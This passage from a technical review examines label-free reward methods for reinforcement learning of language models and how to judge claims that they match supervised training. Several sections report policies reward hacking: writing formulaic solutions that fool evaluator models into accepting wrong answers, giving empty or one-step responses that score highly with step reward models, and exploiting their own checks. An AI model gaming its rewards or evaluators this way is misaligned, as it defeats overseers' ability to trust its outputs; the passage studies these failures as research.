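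Reward accuracy can overstate how useful the rewards are. Suppose that, of 100 responses, 16 share the most common answer, which is wrong, 4 are correct and 80 give other wrong answers. The 80 correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 80%. But the 16 get all the positive rewards and the 4 correct responses get 0, so training moves the model towards the most common wrong answer.

Samples share errors when the errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous question, a tempting shortcut or a false belief from pre-training. Drawing more samples doesn't correct these errors. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.40, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more likely to be the most common.

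Wrong answers also match more often on multiple-choice questions, because there are only a few wrong options. This may help explain why TTRL helped much less on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than on MATH-500. Across six models, the change in score ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points on GPQA-Diamond and from +7.0 to +40.3 on MATH-500. The models may also have known less of the science than of the math.

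Difficulty matters within a subject too. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest, although starting accuracy was similar (25.9% and 22.3%). They attribute the smaller gain to the model's lack of relevant prior knowledge.

A developer can reduce the risk by ignoring weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive labels only when agreement meets a strict standard, and adds negative labels to rule out some of the other answers. EMPO's upper limit on semantic entropy has a similar purpose. But a strict standard can't detect an error that nearly every sample shares. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when these labels are reliable.

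Rephrasing the question, as Co-Reward does, can expose errors that depend on the wording. It is much less likely to expose errors that come from misunderstanding the subject, since the model will probably make the same mistake on both versions of the question.

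## Taking the signal from another model, from consistency across examples, or from checking

If a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, neither its confidence nor a vote among its answers will reveal it. A reward can also come from a second model, from consistency across many examples, or from a check that is easier than solving the problem. Each of these can catch errors that the policy's confidence can't, but policies have learned to exploit several of them too.

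### Likelihood under a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, score a response by how probable it is under a separate model, which they call the verifier. Averaged over a response of $n$ tokens, cross-model entropy (CME) is

$$\mathrm{CME}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier. The reward is the negative of this, so it is the average log-probability reward with another model's probabilities in place of the policy's own. The verifier writes nothing and needs no training. In the main experiments, the program scored each token separately and compared it with the tokens at the same position in the other rollouts.

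Gorbett and Shirazi trained six models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, without its preference labels. The verifier was a larger Gemma model. Two AI judges then compared each model's responses to 805 prompts before and after training. With ties counted as half a win, the trained versions won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons. The two models that had already had full instruction tuning gained least, at 52.5% and 53.3%, which is within the margin of error (about 3.5 points) of an even split.

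The paper describes CME as matching DPO on one of these models, but the CME version won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the DPO version, up from 40.8% for the starting model. A comparison of all three with a fourth model is more favorable to CME, with win rates of 31.0% for the starting model, 36.2% for CME and 37.6% for DPO.

To find out how much the verifier matters, Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight different ones:

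| Verifier | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 55.8% |
| Weakest trained verifier | about 59% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Largest verifier, from the Gemma family | 70.0% |

A capable second model clearly helped, but much of the gain doesn't depend on having one. Using the model as its own verifier gave 13 of the 20 points above an even split, and random weights gave almost 6.

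Gorbett and Shirazi argue that the policy can't game the reward through self-consistency because the verifier is independent of it. This is true in a narrow sense, since the policy gains nothing just by agreeing with itself. It can still gain by writing whatever the verifier expects. For the log-probability of a whole response, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

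so maximising it pulls the policy towards the verifier and also lowers the policy's entropy. With no other term in the objective, the best policy would always write the verifier's single most probable response.

Probable text isn't always good. An exact distance is harder to predict than a vague phrase, so "Oslo is a long way from Paris" could score higher than a response with the right number. Repetition is also easy to predict. Suppose a sensible answer averages a log-probability of −0.6 per token. A response that starts with 20 poor tokens averaging −1.5, then repeats them for another 180 tokens averaging −0.05, scores higher, with an overall average of about −0.2.

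The verifier may also share the policy's errors, because developers train most language models on similar text from the web. If both models have learned the same falsehood, the verifier assigns it a high probability and the correction a low one. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the policy could drift towards the verifier's style or collapse onto the outputs the verifier scores highest. They saw neither, but they didn't test long training runs.

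### Asking an evaluator questions

A more direct approach is to ask a model whether the response is right. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, call their version RLME. An evaluator model reads the problem, the response and a general question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the program records the probability of the desired reply. With several evaluators and questions, the reward is

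$$R(x,y) = \sum_{j,k} v_j\, w_k \log p_{jk}$$

Evaluator $j$ assigns probability $p_{jk}$ to the desired reply to question $k$, and the developer chooses the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$. With one evaluator and one question, a 90% probability of "Yes" gives a reward of −0.11, and a 10% probability gives −2.30.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base learned grade-school mathematics from GSM8K while acting as its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed with every update. Across six runs, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a model trained with the correct answers. Part of the rise probably came from learning the required answer format, as with other base models, but this doesn't affect the comparison because both models had the same starting point. Using a frozen copy of the model as the evaluator worked about as well.

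The choice of question put to the evaluator can also fix a problem that an answer key can't. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in each training prompt, then replaced it with a random one at test time. The model trained with an answer key had learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained. The model trained with an evaluator that was asked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer ignored the false hint and got over 80% right.

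Another RLME experiment combined two rewards, one for matching the correct answer and one from an evaluator for giving an answer that the supplied text supports. Accuracy on 300 questions from FaithEval, where the text contradicts common knowledge, rose from 61.8% to 70.4%. But average accuracy on the reading tasks used in training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on one of them, DROP, it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. The experiment had no version trained on the evaluator's reward alone, so it can't establish how well RLME works in this setting without labels.

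With much longer training on GSM8K, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions became formulaic. They repeated the final answer many times or stated that it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator output "Yes" for wrong answers.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from three other families. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. This is evidence against relying on the independence of evaluators, including in CME, because separate models can share weaknesses and the policy needs to find only one.

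Showing the evaluator the correct answer in 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse, though the method then needs some labels. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose the evaluator gives a persuasive wrong solution a 99% probability of "Yes" and a correct one 95%, so the wrong solution has the higher reward, −0.01 against −0.05. If the evaluator sees the correct answer in 1% of cases and gives the wrong solution a probability of 0.01% in those, the wrong solution's average reward falls to about −0.10, below that of the correct one. RLME doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so it doesn't shrink these rare, large penalties.

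### Scoring the steps of a solution

An evaluator that judges only the whole solution can miss a false step that leads to a plausible answer. A process reward model scores each step separately. Developers usually train one on steps that people have marked as right or wrong, or on step scores estimated using correct final answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train one without either kind of data.

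They start with a language model's own probabilities that each step is correct ($p_t^+$) or incorrect ($p_t^-$). The score for the claim that the first error is at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

If the claim is that there is no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose a solution has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. The score is then highest for an error at step 3:

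| Claim | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | −1.71 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | −0.69 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 | −1.53 |

Gadetsky and colleagues get better judgments by scoring about 13 solutions together. The language model reads the solutions one after another, each with its proposed label, so the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. They then train a reward model to propose the labels with the highest joint score. Once trained, it reads one solution at a time.

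Joint scoring can go wrong because the language model tends to continue any pattern it sees. If every solution is labeled as having an error at the first step, or every solution is labeled as having no error, each label makes the next more probable, whatever the solutions contain. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when these two labels make up more than roughly three-quarters of a batch. That is reasonable for mixed data, but on easy problems, where nearly every solution is correct, the penalty would push the reward model to mark errors in correct solutions.

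The trained model beat the same language model judging each solution separately on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. The trained model's F1 score was 58.3, compared with 49.8, on grade-school problems and 39.8, compared with 26.6, on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. It still located the first error in only 34% of the Omni-MATH solutions that contained one.

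The model's weak error detection mattered less when it picked the best of eight answers. Its choices averaged 60.1% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for nine supervised reward models. The narrow range suggests that this test doesn't distinguish well between reward models.

Used as a reward in RL, the unsupervised model did at least as well on average as checking final answers against an answer key. The table averages accuracy over the same three benchmarks:

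| Policy | Answer key | Supervised step rewards | Unsupervised step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 48.6* |

\* Measured at the last saved checkpoint before reward hacking in at least one run.

The supervised and unsupervised reward models had the same architecture and were trained on the same solutions, but policies exploited them differently. With the supervised model, Qwen2.5-7B began to give empty or meaningless responses after about 30 updates, and these earned a reward of around 0.65. With the unsupervised model, hacking started after about 100 updates, when the policy began to write one correct step and stop. Asked to solve $|2n-7|=3$, for example, it split the problem into two equations and solved neither. These incomplete solutions earned rewards between 0.94 and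 0.99.

The way the program combined step scores helps explain this. It used roughly the lowest score in the response, so each extra step could lower the reward but not raise it. A response with a single correct step avoided that risk, even though it was as useless to the person asking as an empty response. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with the unsupervised rewards without any sign of hacking, while the supervised rewards led to hacking on all three policies.

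To find the cause of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another reward model by ordinary supervised learning, using labels that the unsupervised one had produced. Policies no longer exploited the reward model with empty responses, but instead learned to put the whole solution into one long step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend mainly on the labels, not on whether the reward model learned from them through RL or supervised training.

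A small number of labels doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking by itself. Adding an answer-key reward on 10% of the data didn't prevent it on Qwen2.5-7B, even though 1% was enough in RLME. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that a reward of 0 or 1 can't impose the very large penalties that a logarithm can.

### Finding labels that predict one another

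Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, extends joint scoring to a whole dataset. It assigns true or false labels to claims such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". Training on these labels produces a classifier that can serve as a reward model for RL.

For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ICM tries to maximise

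$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well a pre-trained model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as one label that ranks A above B and another that ranks B above A. The weight $\alpha$ is usually between 20 and 50.

Both terms are necessary. If every claim has the label "true", each label is easy to predict from the rest, but many of the labels contradict each other. Many sets of labels without contradictions are also meaningless. Mutual predictability favours labels that follow a single concept the model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness.

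There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model considers most probable given the others.
3. It looks for contradictions and replaces the labels involved with the consistent combination that has the highest score.
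4. It keeps the change if $U$ has risen by an amount $\Delta$. If $U$ has fallen, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ declines during the search.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, ICM accepts a change that lowers $U$ by 2 about 82% of the time at the beginning and 21% of the time after 1,000 iterations. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, dropped only moderately.

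The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from different sources. The figures are test accuracy in percent:

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Crowdsourced labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |

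Training with ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced labels. Each crowdsourced label came from one annotator, while each test label was a majority vote of four people, so ICM beat individual annotators rather than careful human judgment in general. In a separate test, the models had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

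The researchers then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with 250,000 episodes of RL. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants had about the same average score, but the ICM version scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with that model's preferences, not directly with people's.

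On RewardBench, a test for reward models, the ICM reward model had lower average accuracy than one trained on human labels when each used 5,000 examples. The model trained on human labels also reached 66% on two difficult parts, hard chat and mathematics, where most of the other reward models did little better than chance. With only 512 human labels, it did worse than ICM with 5,000 unlabelled examples. The researchers attribute ICM's weakness on reasoning tasks to its lack of high-quality human labels, which can teach a model things it doesn't already know.

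### Where the labels go wrong

ICM can only find concepts that are prominent in the pre-trained model. To demonstrate this, its designers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to label pairs of poems by quality. The labels matched this person's preferences no better than chance, because nothing in the task pointed to the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a more general condition. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that are easy to describe given the model's prior expectations, and shows that this works when those expectations approximate well how the data arises. Labels that reflect a widespread misconception can be easy to describe given the model's expectations even when those expectations are a poor approximation.

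Later experiments suggest that much of ICM's success on the original benchmarks came from simpler causes. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods without ICM. Prompts containing a few randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. Reusing the model's predictions as examples for the next round and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of that gap.

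They also found that one result had benefited from the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule requires answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. If four wrong answers to a question name different cities, all four must be labelled true or all four false, so the model needs to recognise only one of them as wrong. In the original ablation, removing the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so this leak of label information probably explains a small part of the score.

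Shrivastava and colleagues had difficulty reproducing ICM. When they ran the official code with settings that the original researchers had confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to measure accuracy. ICM is also slow, because checking each change means predicting every label again. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 GPUs.

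The match with correct labels may not extend to larger datasets either. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples raised accuracy by about 10 points with correct labels, but the simple unsupervised methods gained much less or nothing. Some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size, though its labels also come from the model's existing knowledge.

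All of these benchmarks are friendly to unsupervised labelling. They have roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim has a definite answer, and truth is the most obvious way to sort them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these properties:

- Some had a distracting feature. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Another contained political statements, which methods could sort by truth or by political leaning.
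- Some were unbalanced, such as sets of computer commands in which 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe.
- Some mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to check whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions.

No method performed reliably well on any of the three challenges. Most methods sorted the political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about truth. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues replaced ICM with repeated prompting, which needs less compute, so these results don't directly test the full algorithm.

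ICM seems unlikely to avoid the problem, though. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition of an earlier method, contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a model's internal activations. ICM adds mutual predictability partly to prevent this. But labels that follow political leaning can also predict one another and contain no contradictions, so a developer can't tell from a high score which idea the labels follow.

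### When checking is easier than solving

Some tasks have answers that can be checked definitively. In the Countdown task, a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it can reach 49 from 4, 6 and 25 with 4 × 6 + 25. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, many of them equivalent, but checking a proposed expression takes one calculation.

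He et al. used this difference to test self-verification. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 Countdown problems. The policy wrote an expression, then reread it under a second prompt with instructions to check the numbers, operations and result. The reward depended on whether the policy's verdict was "True" or "False".

Both models became more accurate than when the reward was average log-probability. The training curves show that the verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to hack the reward by exploiting its own checks. The verdicts then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

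The recovery in reward accuracy, to somewhat above 0.5, is by itself weak evidence that the policy had learned to solve the problems. If half the solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts every solution also has an accuracy of 0.5. The rise in correct solutions is much better evidence.

In both self-verification and RLME, the policy can evaluate its own outputs. RLME collapsed in long training, but self-verification did not collapse in the Countdown runs. One possible reason is that the Countdown checker is given only the expression, whereas the RLME evaluator is given the whole solution, and confident phrases in it can affect its evaluation. The Countdown runs also lasted only about 500 to 600 steps, so they don't rule out a later collapse.

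Success also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with a detailed prompt that told it to reject empty or malformed expressions and not to look for its own solution, but failed with a shorter prompt that listed much the same conditions. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, rising from above 60% accuracy to over 80%. A model that can't follow the checking instructions gains little from self-verification, even if the check is easy in principle.

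He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, but in this experiment the policy did the checking, and its accuracy as a checker changed during training. A program would have been a better checker for Countdown. The experiment's ground-truth reward came from such a program, which needs no human labels beyond the problem itself. Self-verification is more useful where no such program exists, but answers there are also harder to check correctly.

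Programs already supply rewards in several other areas. Work cited by He and colleagues uses programs to run code, check mathematical results numerically or verify formal proofs. These checks are hard to fool on exactly what they test, but they can miss other errors. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input the tests don't cover, and a proof checker can accept a valid proof of a badly stated theorem.

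### Rewards from unlabelled text

Ordinary text can also provide something to check against. He and colleagues name four kinds of reward that use it:

- Next-token prediction rewards the model for predicting the token that comes next in a document. One example is reinforcement pre-training, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025.
- Reasoning-step prediction does the same for the next step of an argument or solution.
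- Dual reconstruction turns an input into an output and rewards the model if it can recover the input.
- Question generation has a model write questions and answers from a document and uses them as training problems.

In next-token prediction, a program might hide everything after "about" in the sentence "The distance from Oslo to Paris is about 1,340 km". The model reasons, predicts what comes next, and gets a reward if its prediction matches the hidden text. Nobody has to label the sentence, and there is far more text than people could annotate. But a person still wrote the sentence, so the reward depends on whatever the author wrote instead of on an annotator's judgment.

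He and colleagues expect these rewards to scale better than confidence or agreement, because more text brings new information from outside the model, but they didn't test any of them. Each has a weakness. Many tokens are so easy to predict that no reasoning is needed, and others are arbitrary, such as which of two synonyms an author chose. Copying the input makes reconstruction trivial unless something prevents it, as it did in the blank-filling test for summaries. Questions that a model writes from a document may have wrong answers. If the document was in the pre-training data, the model may also earn the reward from memory, without reasoning.

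## Comparing a label-free reward with supervised training

Many papers on label-free rewards report that a model trained without labels matches one trained with them. This claim depends on the model's scores before training, after label-free training and after supervised training. An error in any of them can create a false match or hide a real one.

### What to hold fixed

The training runs being compared should differ only in the reward, so they should use the same starting model, training algorithm, prompts and computing budget. They should also be tested with the same prompt format, sampling temperature and limit on response length.

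*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects published comparisons in which TTRL achieved 109% and 111% of the gain from supervised training on two models. But the TTRL runs trained on the test problems, without their answers, while the supervised runs trained on other problems. The comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the test problems.

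A test of whether a reward is as good as a label should use the same prompts for the label-free and supervised runs. A developer with a thousand labelled problems and a million unlabelled ones needs a different comparison, in which the label-free run also gets the unlabelled problems and the two runs cost the same in total.

The computing budget has to include sampling. TTRL samples twice as many responses as it trains on, so a supervised run that trains on the same number of responses does only half as much sampling.

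A fair test also needs several runs to compare with the label-free one:

| Comparison run | What the difference from the label-free run shows |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with its best prompt | Whether training adds anything that a better prompt can't |
| Reward for a readable answer format only | Whether the model learned more than the format |
| Random reward | Whether the gain depends on the reward at all |
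| Supervised reward, same algorithm | What correct labels would add |

Comparing the two methods requires runs with several random seeds for each. Wilson and colleagues tested models on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, scoring the most common of 64 sampled answers to each problem. Two runs trained with a majority-vote reward scored 54.5% and 53.7%, and two trained with correct answers scored 58.5% and 59.5%. Scores for the same method differed by about a point between seeds, so comparing a single run of each could easily hide a real gap of that size or show one that doesn't exist.

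Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence of a match. If the label-free model is 1 point behind with a margin of error of 4, it could be 5 points behind. Researchers should decide in advance how large a deficit still counts as a match, for example 2 points, and claim a match only if the margin of error rules out a larger deficit. They should report pass@k as well as pass@1, because a reward that makes the model's answers more alike can match supervision when the model gets one attempt but fall behind when it gets many.

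Researchers should also choose the stopping point without test labels, because picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result. If six checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The untrained model has only one score, so its result isn't inflated in this way.

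### The share of the gap closed

If the untrained model scores $B$, the label-free model $L$ and the supervised model $S$, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{L-B}{S-B} = 1 - \frac{S-L}{S-B}$$

A share of 0% means that label-free training achieved nothing, and 100% means that it matched supervision. The right-hand form shows the weakness of the measure. An understated $B$ makes $S-B$ larger and so moves the share towards 100%, even though the label-free model is exactly as far behind as before. With invented scores:

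| Case | Untrained | Label-free | Supervised | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 70 | 75 | 80 | 50% |
| Untrained score too low | 50 | 75 | 80 | 83% |
| Supervised run undertrained | 70 | 75 | 76 | 83% |
| Both errors | 50 | 75 | 76 | 96% |

If a better prompt alone would have raised the untrained model's score to 76, the true share in the second row is −25%, because label-free training left the model with a lower score than the better prompt would have. CAGSR's published shares may contain the error in the third row, because the supervised model used for comparison was trained on only 1,000 labelled prompts.

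Wilson and colleagues report that Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on two mathematics tests from 4.6% to 62.1%. Training on correct answers raised it to 65.4%, so Intuitor achieved 95% of the supervised gain. But the untrained model had mostly written nonsense. If a better prompt had raised its score to 50% before training, and the final scores were the same, Intuitor's share of the gain would have been 79%.

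Reporting relative gains exaggerates improvement even more. *RESTRAIN*, a method that penalises overconfident responses and problems with little agreement, reports improvements of up to 140.7% on AIME 2025. A rise of 7 percentage points, from 5% to 12%, would be a 140% improvement.

The share is also unreliable when supervised training gains little. If training on correct answers gains 4.5 points and label-free training gains 3.4, the share is 76%. An error of 1 point in each gain could put it anywhere from 44% to 126%.

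### Majority votes compared with correct answers

Some of the best-known evidence for a match comes from Shafayat and colleagues, who in 2025 introduced self-rewarded training (SRT). It uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, but on an ordinary training set. Wilson and colleagues read these approximate MATH-500 scores off the original graphs, at the last step of training:

| Starting model | Training problems | Untrained | Majority vote | Correct answers | Share closed |
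|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-12K | 43 | 78.5 | 78 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Big-Math | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH-12K | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO | 52 | 71 | 86.5 | 55% |

Two of the four nearly matched supervised training. The largest shortfall was on DAPO, a harder set of problems. Shafayat and colleagues also found that longer training led to reward hacking and a sudden collapse, so the result depends on how long the models have trained when they are compared. *Co-rewarding* likewise reports that performance with majority voting declined sharply on three Qwen models trained on MATH.

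Wilson and colleagues suggest why votes that are often wrong can work nearly as well as correct answers. Each training update sums contributions from many problems. With 64 to 128 problems per update, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. Otherwise the errors largely cancel, while the contributions of correct labels add up.

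To test this, they measured the direction of the update that each reward produced on the same responses. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point the same way. After they corrected for the choice of problems, the cosine between the majority-vote and correct-answer updates was 1 within the margin of error on all five Qwen and Llama models tested.

They then corrupted the correct labels on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping about 20% of them at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share, but choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. The two methods had the same error rate at 20%, so the damage came from the pattern the errors shared.

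This also helps explain how training can correct a wrong majority. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, which were not used in training, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 and correct on 68. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of the wrong majority answers had become correct, and only 3 of the correct ones had become wrong.

Even so, correct answers still won over a whole run. On all of MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base gained the following number of percentage points in 20 steps:

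| Measure | Majority-vote reward | Correct answers | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 23.7 | 26.2 | 90% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 2.6 | 9.9 | 26% |

The same two training runs could therefore support either the claim that votes nearly match supervision or the claim that votes achieve a quarter of supervision's gain. Wilson and colleagues trained only this model, for 26 steps. They expect votes to fail where errors recur across problems, as with common misconceptions.

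### Using the vote as a hint instead of a reward

A stronger claim comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*. Their method, U-OPSD, uses the majority answer to build a worked example for the model to learn from:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem. The program skips the problem unless at least half of them give the same answer.
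2. The longest response with the majority answer becomes the reference solution.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, reads the problem and the reference solution, followed by a response that reached a different answer. At each token of that response, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
4. The model being trained, the student, sees the same response without the reference solution. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

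The supervised version, OPSD, shows the teacher a correct solution instead. Li and colleagues compared both with other methods on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In thinking mode, these models reason at length before they answer. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Correct answers used | 4B | 8B | 4B, thinking | 8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
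| None | – | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| SFT | Yes | 42.7 | 43.4 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 45.9 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| OPSD | Yes | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| TTRL | No | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Intuitor | No | 42.0 | 43.5 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| U-OPSD | No | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

U-OPSD beat all the supervised methods with thinking off and at least matched them with thinking on. But this is weak evidence for label-free rewards, because TTRL used the same kind of vote as a reward and gained 0.8 points on the smaller model and nothing on the larger one with thinking off. U-OPSD's gains came from the detailed correction at every token, which the teacher needed the full reference solution to provide. When the teacher was given only the majority answer, the trained 8B model scored below the untrained one.

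The table also shows that a comparison with "supervised training" is too vague unless it names the method. On the 8B model without thinking, U-OPSD's gain was 127% of OPSD's and 577% of GRPO's. A similar percentage would be meaningless for SFT, which lowered the score.

U-OPSD's lead over OPSD is less secure than it looks. For both methods, Li and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 25 steps for 150 steps and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks. They allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens when training U-OPSD and 1,024 when training OPSD, though they cite earlier results in which the longer limit made little difference to OPSD. They didn't repeat the runs with different seeds. On the 8B model, their default version of U-OPSD scores 54.3 in the main results and 57.1 in the ablations, and this 2.8-point difference is larger than its 2.3-point lead over OPSD.

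Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *On-Policy Self-Training*, where they re-implemented U-OPSD on two small Gemma 4 models and compared it with supervised OPSD and with their own method, OPST. OPST doesn't need a set of problems. Given a topic such as "Abstract Algebra", the model writes questions with explanations and answers. The program keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer when it solves the question afresh and when it solves a paraphrase. It also drops questions that the student always answers correctly. The teacher then sees the explanation and answer, while the student sees only the question.

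The scores below are averages over multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense, plus GSM8K in thinking mode. The share of the gap to supervised OPSD is in brackets:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised OPSD | U-OPSD | OPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 38.3 | 46.6 | 44.6 (76%) | 45.6 (88%) |
| E2B, thinking | 58.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 (68%) | 63.0 (105%) |
| E4B | 46.1 | 54.3 | 49.8 (45%) | 52.2 (74%) |
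| E4B, thinking | 71.3 | 75.3 | 73.2 (48%) | 76.0 (118%) |

U-OPSD trailed supervised OPSD in all four settings, which suggests that its reported advantage over using correct solutions isn't general. This doesn't refute the original result, because the models and tasks differ from those in the original work and a re-implementation may be less well tuned.

Sick and colleagues also ran a control that works like a random reward. On MMLU, the E2B model without thinking gained 10.2 points with OPST. It still gained 3.1 points when the teacher had no hint, and 2.7 when the hint came from a different problem, so roughly 30% of the gain didn't depend on the content of the hint. In a separate test without the filters, they made 75% of the answers in the hints wrong, and the model still gained 3.3 points. This is about as much as it gained with no hint, so it may not show that the method is robust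 to errors.

The topics were also chosen to suit the tests, and the results in the table come from separate models trained for separate benchmarks. A single E2B model trained on three sets of topics together kept most of the gains on the matching tests, but its MATH-500 score fell from 56.5% to 51.6%.

### Random and wrong rewards that also raise scores

The random-reward control became important after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no information about correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose under every one of them. Shao and colleagues reported these gains in percentage points:

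| Reward | Gain | Share of the supervised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 21.4 | 74% |
| Answer format only | 13.8 | 47% |

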